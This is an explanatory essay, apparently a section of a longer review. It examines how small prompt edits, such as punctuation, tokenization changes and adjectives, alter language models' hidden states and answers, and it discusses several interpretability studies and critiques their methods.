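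Jerpelea then trained a model with 110 million parameters on these documents alone. A linear probe on its residual stream identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the model that wrote the documents. Another model, trained on text where the direction changed at random instead of moving to a neighbour, reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the accuracy therefore came from recognizing faint traces in the words, and a little from having learned which direction tends to follow which. This is good evidence that next-token training can preserve hints that no reader would notice, although the variable was artificial and the model small.

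Evidence from an ordinary model on ordinary text is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like belief states, as triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Of 13 candidates, five passed a test of whether a position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than the best single feature did. Levinson calls these positive results preliminary. A candidate that seemed to separate instructional, promotional and metadata text failed the test, as did one that seemed to separate conversational from formal text. Gemma may still represent formality, since a single feature could carry all of that information. But these results don't prove that the model estimates how likely each kind of document is, as in the full-stop example.

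### Copying

A model often has to reproduce text exactly. If someone pastes in a program with a variable called `user_id`, a correction that calls it `userId` may not run. Quotations, names and file paths also have to be copied exactly, and a text that has used "colour" once will probably use it again.

Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers can copy earlier text using attention heads they called induction heads. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okonjo", where "Okonjo" is a single token, and later reaches "Ms" again. An attention head in an earlier layer has added information about the preceding token to the state at each position, so the state at "Okonjo" includes the information that "Ms" came before it. At the second "Ms", the induction head attends to "Okonjo" because "Ms" preceded it, and raises that token's logit. The state at "Okonjo" must be distinguishable from the state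 for any other spelling, even though copying the name requires no understanding of it.

Losing the exact form of a word greatly increases a model's prediction loss. If a model merged "colour" and "color" into one state and both spellings were equally common, it could do no better than give each a 50% probability, which would add 0.69 nats of loss every time the word came up. That is more than a hundred times the 0.006 nats in the "However" example.

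Copying also has a consequence for the merging rule. A user can always follow up with "Did I put a full stop after Spain?", and the right answer depends on the full stop. Strictly speaking, then, two different prompts almost never imply the same distribution over all futures, however alike they are in meaning. (This is an inference from the rule, and no experiment has to confirm it.)

But copying is a weaker explanation for the difference at the colon in "Answer:", because the colon's state doesn't need to contain the full stop for the model to answer the follow-up. The model can attend directly to the full stop's position. One reason for the colon's state to differ is that the full stop changes what is likely to come next. Where it doesn't, the difference may remain just because removing it wouldn't have lowered the training loss.

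### Room for the detail

Keeping so much detail would be a problem if each feature of the text needed its own dimension. In practice, features can share dimensions with little interference. Qwen3.5-9B has 4,096 numbers per position. Take two random directions in a space of that size, and rotate the space so that the first lies along one axis. The cosine between them is then just the second vector's entry on that axis. The squares of its 4,096 entries add up to 1, so on average each square is 1/4,096, and the typical size of an entry is

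1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

The typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. In three dimensions, the typical cosine would be 0.58. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which form about 5 billion pairs, we would expect fewer than one pair to have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

The overlaps add up when many features are active together. If a model reads one feature while 100 others of equal strength are active, their combined interference is typically √100/64, or 16% of the feature's own strength. With 1,000 active features, it is about half. So a model can have a very large number of features as long as only a fraction of them are active at any one position. Adding a direction for "the last sentence had no full stop" to thousands of others causes them very little interference.

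Belief states are harder to fit, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve yes/no properties of a text (formal or not, British spelling or not, and so on) have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, so storing a separate probability for each combination would use the model's whole width. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a solution. If the properties are independent given the text so far, the model can track each one in its own set of directions, which takes only twelve dimensions in total.

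This shows only that there is room for these differences. Training doesn't assign directions at random, and many properties of real text depend on one another. Shai and colleagues expect that the full belief state for natural language would not fit in the residual stream, so models would have to compress it. What they would discard is an open question. If space is limited, a model is more likely to discard information about a full stop, which lowers the loss by 0.006 nats, than about a spelling, which lowers it by 0.69.

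### What the account predicts about answers

For an ideal predictor, the full-stop example does predict how large the effect on an answer should be. If the answer depends on the kind of document but not otherwise on the full stop, then

P(answer | full stop) − P(answer | no full stop) = (0.75 − 0.125) × (P(answer | formal) − P(answer | chat))

For "However", this gives 0.625 × 8 = 5 percentage points, which is the gap between 8% and 3%. If "Madrid" follows in 99% of formal texts and 97% of chats, the full stop should change its probability by 1.25 points. It can't change the most likely answer, because "Madrid" is the most likely in both kinds of text and therefore in any weighted average of them. By this reasoning, a trivial edit should flip an answer only when the most likely answer differs between kinds of text, or when the edit carries some other information.

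To calculate this for real text, we would need to know how often each kind of text in the training data omits the full stop and what answers follow. Even then, the formula would describe an ideal predictor, and there is good evidence that real models fall short of one.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the merging rule directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where two routes to the same intersection with the same destination ahead allow the same continuations. The models' preferred next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. Yet depending on the training data, the models accepted the same continuations after two equivalent routes in only 5% to 50% of cases. An ideal predictor could also store which route the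 taxi had taken, but that information would not change which turns it predicted were possible.

Eight chat models did little better on puzzles about three people in three seats. If two sets of clues allow the same seatings, a model should accept the same further statements after either set. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time, and the best model did so 53% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the sets of clues differ by far more than a full stop. The test is also strict, since a model fails on a pair if it accepts even one statement after one set and rejects it after the other, but the failures are too common to be occasional slips.

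One reason is that next-token training may put little pressure on a model to discard such differences. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Details of how a sequence reached its current state can also affect what a model learns later. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained several kinds of network on sequences of moves along a line with five positions. They then fine-tuned the networks on small tasks where the answer depended only on the current position. On a scale where 1 means a network always gives the same answer for the same position, the transformer scored 0.48 and four other architectures scored between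 0.57 and 0.78.

Larger models still respond to wording. Kunievsky and Evans reworded requests by translating them through two other languages and back into English, then compared how much the answers of five models varied with a request's purpose and with its phrasing. Purpose accounted for a larger share of the variation in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and phrasing for a slightly larger share. Both shares can rise because the remainder, random variation between answers to the same prompt, shrinks.

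## What do a punctuation mark and an added adjective do inside the model?

The full stop after "Spain" adds one token and leaves the others unchanged, but many one-character edits change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text.

### How one character re-cuts its neighbours

GPT-2's tokenizer joins a space to the word after it and treats capital and small letters as different characters. As a result, it cuts the name "Ralph" in four ways:

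| How the name appears | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "Ralph" after a space | " Ralph" |
| "Ralph" at the start of the text | "R", "alph" |
| "ralph" after a space | " r", "alph" |
| "ralph" at the start of the text | "ral", "ph" |

Typing the name in lower case mid-sentence replaces one token with two. The old token and the new ones have separate rows in the embedding table, and nothing in the architecture marks them as spellings of the same name, so the model has to learn the connection from its training text.

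A trailing space causes a different problem. Suppose the right answer to a prompt is "Ralph". If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the model can give the name as the single token " Ralph", which includes the space. If the user types a space after the colon, the tokenizer makes that space a separate token. " Ralph" would then produce two spaces in a row, so the model has to start with "R" instead. A separate space token followed by a word is rare in training, because a single space in ordinary text is nearly always part of the next word's token.

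How a colon changes a prompt's tokens depends on the characters next to it. Adding a colon after "Answer" adds one token. But GPT-2 has a single token for a closing bracket followed by a colon, so adding a colon to "Answer (one word)" replaces ")" with "):" and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Llama 3's tokenizer joins a colon to a line break that follows it, so pressing Enter after "Answer:" replaces the last token of the prompt. The model begins its answer from that token's position.

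When an edit splits a word into several tokens, the early layers have to recombine them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced this in Llama2-7B with activation patching, using words that the tokenizer splits in two. Before layer 1, the second token's position holds only its own embedding. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, more than any other single component, and later layers added little. Attention in that layer also moves information between ordinary neighbouring words, but its effect is about eight times larger when the two tokens form one word. The model can therefore recover much of the word's representation quickly, although the result need not match what a single token would have produced.

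### Punctuation as a store of context

Some of a model's internal activity is specific to punctuation. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) examined SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal vectors down into thousands of separate features. They found features that respond to the ends of sentences and others that respond to dashes or list markers. Another language model described these features based on the passages that activated them most, so the descriptions show what the features respond to but not what the model does with them.

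A punctuation mark's position can also hold information about the text before it. One plausible reason is that a full stop has little meaning of its own to represent, unlike a word such as "Spain", and comes when the sentence is complete.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single position. They combined the hidden states for one token from all layers into one vector and gave it to a second copy of the model, which they trained to write out everything before that token. The score for the token at position i is

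Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the combined vector and w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the earlier tokens. A low score means that the copy gave the true text a high probability. On passages from Wikipedia, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores across the OPT, Phi and Llama families, and nouns were among the highest.

By the injectivity theorem, a noun's final state also almost surely identifies all the preceding text. The score therefore measures how easily this particular decoder can recover that text from the state at a given position, not whether the information is there.

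To see whether models depend on such tokens, the team deleted them from two tests. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters took both. With the original text, they scored 36–43% on MMLU and 37–42% on BABILong. The table shows how many percentage points they lost:

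| Deleted | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| All punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Stopwords (common function words) | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 4.0 to 7.9 | 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

The −0.1 means that Llama-3-8B did very slightly better without articles. The abstract singles out commas, but the experiment removed all punctuation at once, so it can't show what commas contribute.

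Every model did worse without punctuation, and the loss was larger on the long texts. This fits the idea that punctuation stores context. A simpler explanation is that text stripped of small words and punctuation can be ambiguous and looks unlike almost anything in the training data. The GPT-4o condition, which pruned the text more carefully, addresses the ambiguity but not the unfamiliarity. On BABILong, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more from this careful pruning than from losing every stopword and punctuation mark (6.1 points against 5.9 for Mistral, 5.8 against 4.4 for Qwen). If the losses came mainly from deleting stored context, the cruder deletion should have done more harm.

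A better test changes what a comma's position holds and leaves the text alone. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this with Pythia-2.8B. They gave the model short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, followed by an invitation to a gala and an unfinished sentence such as "John feels very". The model's preference is the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous". The team then swapped in values from a story with the likes and dislikes reversed, holding the attention shares fixed so that the model couldn't just look elsewhere:

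- Swapping the values at the whole phrase, comma included, reduced the preference by 75%.
- Swapping only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%.
- Swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%.

The comma had about as much effect as the words "John hates parties". In a variant with full stops, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when no irrelevant text followed the phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of it followed each one.

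The result partly carried over to real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues had found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative sentiment. They erased this direction while Pythia-2.8B processed reviews that it had classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. Erasing it at every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Erasing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, even though the commas did not necessarily come after the words expressing the opinion.

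The researchers altered what the model held at the commas' positions but didn't delete commas from the text, so this doesn't mean that a model needs the comma. Without one, the model might collect the same information at the next word. In "Name the capital of Spain Answer:", for instance, the model can draw on all the words at "Answer" that it could have drawn on at a full stop after "Spain".

### When attention to punctuation means little

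Heavy attention to a comma is not good evidence that the comma stores information. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head must attend to some tokens even when no earlier token is relevant. Researchers call a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning an "attention sink", and it is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this explanation of sinks in terms of the softmax function. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing information across positions too much.

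Punctuation may play a similar role. *What Layers When* (2025) added gates to a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, so that training could determine how much each layer contributes at each token. Punctuation and the start marker got exceptionally high gate values in every layer. The paper suggests that these tokens either absorb surplus attention or mark boundaries in the text, but it doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

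A sink can also affect later tokens without summarizing anything. *Attention Sinks* (2025) gives a mathematical construction in which all the tokens after a separator attend to it and pick up the same tag. The next attention layer can then treat the tagged tokens differently from those before the separator. An extra comma could in principle divide a prompt this way, but the construction proves only that a transformer can do it.

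Tigges and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting each attention share by the size of the vector that comes with it, so a sink that passes on almost nothing counts for little. Their swaps are stronger evidence, because a comma that contributed nothing could not have changed the answer.

### Full stops in three small models

*GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (Chauhan and Geiger, 2024) found that GPT-2 gathers information about rules and sentences at full stops. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models do the same. The researchers used puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", which a model must answer with true, false or unknown. All three models tested were near chance at first, so the researchers fine-tuned them to 93–96%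 accuracy.

The researchers change the hidden states after a given layer in two ways. To test whether punctuation is necessary in that layer, they set the states at all full stops and question marks to zero, leave the rest alone, and check whether accuracy collapses. To test whether it is sufficient, they set all the other states to zero instead and check whether accuracy stays high.

| Model | Parameters | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
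|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 1.3 billion | first and last | first only |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

The GPT-2 result is less striking than it looks. The team tested the two punctuation marks separately only in GPT-2, where the question mark accounts for most of the effect in the late layers. In the example puzzles, the question mark is the last token, and a model produces its answer from the last position. By the late layers, that position should contain most of the information the answer requires, whichever symbol is there.

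The full stops provide better evidence. They were necessary in GPT-2's first five layers (0 to 4), although not sufficient there. However, a state of all zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so zeroing can do damage unrelated to the lost information. The results can also be hard to interpret. In layer 4, GPT-2 did well when the researchers kept only the question mark, but did worse as they restored more of the other words while keeping the full stops at zero. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the restored words dilute the question mark.

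The researchers also tried swapping states between prompts instead of setting them to zero. For example, they took the state at the first full stop in a prompt beginning "Ben is purple." and copied it into the same position in a prompt beginning "Dave is nice." They then asked whether Ben is purple. If the model answers as though it had been given the "Ben" prompt, the full stop must have carried the fact. In DeepSeek, the rate of such answers was just above 20% in the first layers, rose to about 60% at layer 4, and then fell back to 20%. The rate also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had almost no effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the states at the sentence's words stopped working at about the layer where swapping the full stop worked best, as one would expect if the fact moved from the words to the full stop.

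The team suggests that models with short context windows rely more on such summaries, or that Gemma differs because it learned partly by imitating a larger model. Comparing three models can't show whether either explanation is right, because they also differ in size, architecture and training data. None has more than 2 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern from GPT-2 to Gemma continues, current large models may rely less on full stops to store context, but that is a guess.

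### From the adjective to the noun

An adjective gives later positions something definite to pick up. In "Write a short proof that √2 is irrational", the position of "short" has no access to "proof", which comes after it. The first position that can combine the two is "proof" itself. (In French, where the adjective would usually follow the noun, the combining would start at the adjective.)

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same step for "river" and "bank". When the attention score from "bank" to "river" is high, the attention output at "bank" includes much of the vector from "river", so the state at "bank" moves towards the waterside meaning. Similarly, the state at "proof" includes some information from "short", and every later position can use information from either word.

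A head that does this doesn't necessarily recognize adjectives. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a head in Pythia-14M that attends strongly to the modifier just before a noun, as in "friendly lamb". When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so it was following position rather than grammar. Pythia-14M is one of the smallest language models studied, though, with only 14 million parameters.

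The result of the combination is often close to simple addition. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, took 8,956 compound words and tried to predict each one's vector from its parts:

vector for "bookstore" ≈ vector for "book" + vector for "store"

The cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector averaged 0.85 for embedding models from Google and Mistral, which turn a whole text into one vector, and 0.61 for OpenAI's. With Mistral's model, the similarity was slightly higher for invented words such as "zoodough" (0.862) than for the real compounds (0.854), so the model hadn't just memorized the compounds. The older model BERT scored 0.89, but this means little because random pairs of compounds in BERT were also very similar.

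Nagar and colleagues report that results for simple adjective–noun pairs support these findings. But these are finished vectors for short texts, not hidden states inside a chat model. Addition also can't fully explain how adjectives combine with nouns, because it would make "small" shift "elephant" and "mouse" by the same vector, although a small elephant is much bigger than a large mouse.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether models can tell which inferences an adjective allows. A new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. A small elephant is an animal, but not a small animal. Across four model families with 2 to 14 billion parameters, probes recovered the right inferences from the hidden states more often than chance, usually best in the middle layers. The models' own answers varied widely. On the test with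 the alleged thief, Llama-2-7B scored 78 out of 100 and its instruction-tuned version scored 18.

The high scores are somewhat suspect. Three models got exactly 78.49 on that test, and five of the twelve models got exactly 33.33 on the elephant test. A model that always gives the same answer on an evenly split yes/no test scores 33.33, so some of these models may have ignored the adjective completely. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes can't show that the models use the distinction.

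### What happens when researchers swap the adjective

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the states of adjectives between prompts. In GPT-2, swaps in an early layer often changed the answer, but swaps in a late layer seldom did, probably because by then the other positions already contain the information from the adjective that affects the answer. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern for "not" in Gemma 3-12B, where most of its effect passed through the words after it.

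An adjective's own position may influence the output through more layers in some sentences than in others. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state of "happy" with that of "great". GPT-2 answered as though the rule said "great" about 50% of the time when the swap was in the first layer, but only 5% when it was in layer 6. In "All blue things are nice", the rate never fell below about 40% in any of the three models. They conclude that the models reuse a rule about "all" things in every layer.

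The 40% doesn't support that conclusion. No attention steps follow GPT-2's last layer, so swapping a state in the middle of the prompt after that layer can't affect the position that gives the answer. Any answers that match after such a swap would have matched without it. The 40% is therefore at least partly a baseline, and the flat rates in DeepSeek and Gemma may be entirely baseline.

Tigges and colleagues traced in more detail how adjectives that express an opinion affect the output. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads copied the sentiment of "horrible" and "hated" to the second "movie", which has no sentiment of its own. Later heads read it from there and from the original words. Swapping only the sentiment direction at the adjective and the verb flipped 58% of the predictions between positive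 and negative. Swapping everything that the relevant heads used at those positions flipped 97%.

One direction thus accounts for much of the effect, but not all. In Pythia-1.4B, a swap along the best direction flipped every answer on the template sentences but only 53.5% on real reviews. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also questions whether a single direction is enough, and examines whether the representation changes with how a writer uses the sentiment word.

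### A short proof and a brilliant proof

"A short proof" and "a brilliant proof" each add one token to "a proof", and the model combines both adjectives with the noun in the same way. But "short" narrows the request by ruling out a three-page proof, while "brilliant" mostly sets a tone. A user who means "elegant" by "brilliant" may disagree, so the distinction is a matter of judgement. The tests by Dhar and colleagues wouldn't distinguish the two adjectives, because a short proof and a brilliant proof are both proofs.

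Training on prediction suggests how the effects of "short" and "brilliant" should differ. Text that follows a request for a short proof tends to end soon, so "short" helps the model predict how detailed each step is and where the proof stops. "Brilliant" is evidence about the kind of document, perhaps an admiring article rather than a textbook, and should mainly affect word choice. We can't infer from this which adjective moves the hidden states further, because "brilliant" could cause the larger shift at "proof" and still leave the mathematics unchanged.

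The literature seems to lack a direct comparison of the two. The swapping experiments with adjectives used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the most detailed of them concern sentiment, which is closer to "brilliant" than to "short". A researcher could use the same method here, copying the state at "proof" from the "short" prompt into the "brilliant" one, layer by layer, and measuring the length of the resulting proof. If this shortened the proof, the state at the noun would contain the restriction. If only copying the state at "short" itself had this effect, the model would be attending to the adjective as it writes.

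## Does the gap between near-identical prompts grow or shrink through the layers?

Adding a full stop after "Spain" changes the hidden state at the colon in the first layer, and each later layer can widen or narrow the gap between the two prompts. Published studies seem to disagree about which happens, mostly because they measure different things. Liu and Chu (ACL, July 2026) report that models push equivalent prompts apart. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between them rises from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model brings equivalent pieces of code closer together in its middle layers and separates them again at the end.

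### Twelve templates in eleven models

Liu and Chu found that the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts generally grew with depth, though it dropped suddenly in some layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put every question into 12 templates. One template only adds "Answer:" after the options, and another opens with "Could you provide a response to the following question". They ran these prompts through 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and measured the Euclidean distance between hidden states.

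Liu and Chu contrast language models with ResNet-101, an image classifier that they trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. The network moves pictures of the same class closer together through the first three of its four stages. Liu and Chu call this clustering and argue that language models don't do it for equivalent prompts. They think a language model has to learn each wording separately, and that it learns some better than others.

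### From distance to probability

To connect distance with output, Liu and Chu treat everything above a given layer as a function f that turns a hidden state h into the log probability of the right answer. The gradient g lists how fast f changes as each entry of h changes. If the two prompts have states h₀ and h₁, and Δh = h₁ − h₀, then a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(h₁) − f(h₀) = g · Δh + remainder

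Here g is the gradient at h₀, and g · Δh is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The remainder shrinks faster than Δh as the two states approach each other, so Liu and Chu drop it. The sum of products also equals ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ, where ‖ ‖ means length and θ is the angle between the vectors. A cosine is never above 1 or below −1, so to first order

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The change in log probability is at most the gradient's length times the distance. The gradient gets smaller in later layers, but the distance grows enough that the product rises with depth in every model and dataset tested. Liu and Chu conclude that the bound never gets low enough to force the two log probabilities to agree, and that this is why models are sensitive to wording.

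This argument has several problems. The first is that an effect can be small even when its upper bound is high. In the earlier three-number example, the colon's state is (2, 1, 2) without the full stop and (2, 2, 1) with it, so Δh = (0, 1, −1). The gradients (0, 0.2, −0.2) and (0, 0.2, 0.2) have the same length, so they give the same bound of 0.4, but the first produces a change of 0.4 and the second a change of zero.

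Liu and Chu repeated the analysis with a random digit as the next token instead of an answer letter. The bound was higher for digits than for letters, but the actual change in log probability was much lower.

The bound's rise with depth doesn't matter, because the bounds at all layers apply to the same number, the change in log probability between the two prompts. The lowest valid bound therefore sets the limit on that change, even if it comes from an early layer and the bounds at later layers are higher.

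Finally, the formula may not be a bound over a distance of 70, because it ignores how the gradient changes between the two states. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the right one leads by 2 logits. Its log probability is −0.13, and the gradient with respect to the lead is 0.12. If rewording the prompt cuts the lead by 10 logits, the formula gives a maximum change of 1.2, but the log probability falls to −8.0, a change of 7.9. A true bound would use the largest gradient anywhere between the two states, which here is almost 1. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add higher-order terms.

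### Setting the gap to zero

A more direct test is to remove the gap and see what happens to the output. Liu and Chu did this with a form of activation patching, overwriting a prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt. They then compared the result with the equivalent prompt's normal output. These are the averages for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions:

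| Where they overwrote the state | Difference in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway up | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 2.1 |

(The last column assumes natural logarithms.) Overwriting the state reduced the difference at all three depths, in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice datasets. Liu and Chu take this to confirm that the distance causes the sensitivity.

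However, the difference never reached zero. Later layers compute only from the hidden states they receive, so the outputs would have been identical if every position had held the same state as in the other prompt. The procedure must therefore have left other positions unchanged, and later layers still used them. This is also a problem for the bound, which allows no change when Δh is zero, because it covers only one position and the output depends on many.

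The pattern with depth was almost inevitable. When the researchers overwrite the final position's state closer to the output, fewer layers remain in which other positions can affect the answer, and in the last layer the difference must be zero. The experiment shows that this state carries much of what differs between the prompts, but it doesn't show that distance is what matters. To test that, one could move the state equally far in a random direction and check whether the answer changes as much.

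### Sensitivity scores and templates

Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. For each question, it calculates the fraction of template pairs in which one template gives a right answer and the other a wrong one, then averages these fractions over all questions. With 12 templates there are 66 pairs, so if nine templates give right answers and three give wrong ones, the fraction for that question is 27/66, or 0.41.

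Within each family, models with a higher average bound had higher scores, but each family has only two or three models. Llama 3.2 has two, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Models in a family also differ in size, which could affect both the bound and the score.

Liu and Chu also tested whether the template or the question explains more of the variation in the next token's logit. The template explained more in every model except the two smallest GPT-2s, usually by a wide margin. They find this counterintuitive, but the templates' different endings explain it. Four of the templates end with "Answer:", three with an instruction to reply A, B, C or D, and five right after the last option. A letter is a natural continuation after "Answer:", while a line break is more likely after the last option, so a good model should give the letter different logits in these cases.

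Logits are also a poor quantity to compare across prompts. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it would count as an effect of the template in this analysis.

The different endings also affect the distance of 70, because the last token is a colon in some prompts and part of an answer option in others. Some of that distance may come from the model correctly representing that an answer should come next in one prompt but not in the other, rather than from a failure to recognize equivalent prompts.

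### Typos move the state further than synonyms

This problem is less likely to affect the comparison of smaller edits. Liu and Chu made at most three small changes at a time to the body of a prompt. In most models and datasets, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, case and punctuation, then synonyms chosen by GPT-5.4.

Liu and Chu attribute this order to the tokenizer, since a typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Based on meaning alone, one might expect the opposite order, because a synonym can shift the sense a little, while a typing error leaves the intended word obvious.

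Li and colleagues found similar evidence in models' outputs. They rewrote Java and Python programs without changing what the programs do, using six rules for renaming variables and 18 for adding spaces. They then asked nine models to fix, summarize or translate each program, and checked whether the result still passed its tests. In DeepSeek-Coder-33B, renaming changed a pass into a failure or the reverse in 10.8% of cases where it altered how a name split into tokens, and in 6.6% where it didn't. The programs in the first group may also have contained more names to change, so tokenization may not explain the whole difference.

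Liu and Chu also replaced single words in the template, and the distances depended on the word's position. In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, changing a word in the second half of the template moved the state further than changing one in the first half. The largest Qwen1.5 model showed the opposite pattern, while GPT-2 and Pythia had no such shift with size. Each result comes from only three variants, and some of the replacements aren't synonyms. In the first half, for example, "helpful" in "a very helpful AI assistant" is replaced with "useful", "smart" or "friendly".

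They also compared changing words with moving them. According to the main text, moving words causes the larger distance, but according to the appendix, changing them does in all cases, so neither ranking is usable.

### Longer vectors or different directions

Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must come from vectors that were not scaled to length 1. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. The contrast between a classifier that moves its inputs closer together and language models that move theirs farther apart therefore relies on two different measures.

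Liu and Chu don't report the vectors' lengths, so we can infer little about direction from a distance of 70. If both vectors are 50 long, they are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, but if both are 700 long, the cosine similarity is 0.995. Vectors may well get longer with depth, because every layer adds to the residual stream.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as "bank" for a riverbank and for a financial institution. It uses cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), which ignores vector length. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance rose from 0.48 in the early layers to 0.55 in the middle layers, then fell back to 0.48 in the late layers.

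Suppose that the vectors have lengths of 1, 20 and 70 in these three groups of layers. (The lengths are invented.) For vectors of equal length, the Euclidean distance is the length times √(2 × cosine distance):

| Layers | Cosine distance | Invented length | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.48 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 20 | 21.0 |
| Late | 0.48 | 70 | 68.6 |

The Euclidean distance rises from about 1 to about 69, much like Liu and Chu's curve, although the angle between the vectors is no larger at the end than at the start. Liu and Chu's prompts are different from these word pairs, so this doesn't prove that growing vector length explains their result, but it could explain nearly all of it.

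In some reported cases, the gap grows even after allowing for the length of the hidden states. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images under two different instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They divided the squared distance between the two sets of hidden states by the squared length of the first set. This ratio rose from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. For vectors of equal length, a ratio of 0.01 means a cosine similarity of 0.995 and a ratio of 1 means 0.5. But the two instructions call for different answers, so the model has to separate them to answer correctly.

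Correcting for length still leaves a distortion. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) examined about 500,000 hidden states per layer in models including Pythia-1.4B, which Liu and Chu also used. They found that a single direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variation between a transformer's states, but not of the factual information that their probes could recover.

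Such a direction can hide differences in the other directions. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although the similarity of their last two entries alone is 0. If the first entry typically varies by 50 and the others by 1, dividing each entry by its typical variation gives (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0.8. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz apply a more general version of this correction, called whitening, before comparing models. The other studies use uncorrected distances or cosines.

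### Where in the prompt the comparison takes place

How the gap changes through the layers depends on which token position researchers compare. At some positions the gap starts at zero and can only grow, while at others it starts near its maximum and has little room to grow.

Li and colleagues compared states at the last token of each passage they had rewritten. For example, the tokenizer splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but it splits ". factorial" into "." and " factorial". They therefore compared "ial" with " factorial", which have unrelated rows in the embedding table, so the cosine similarity in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was almost 0 at the input. It rose, levelled off in the middle layers for most rules, and fell again in the last layer.

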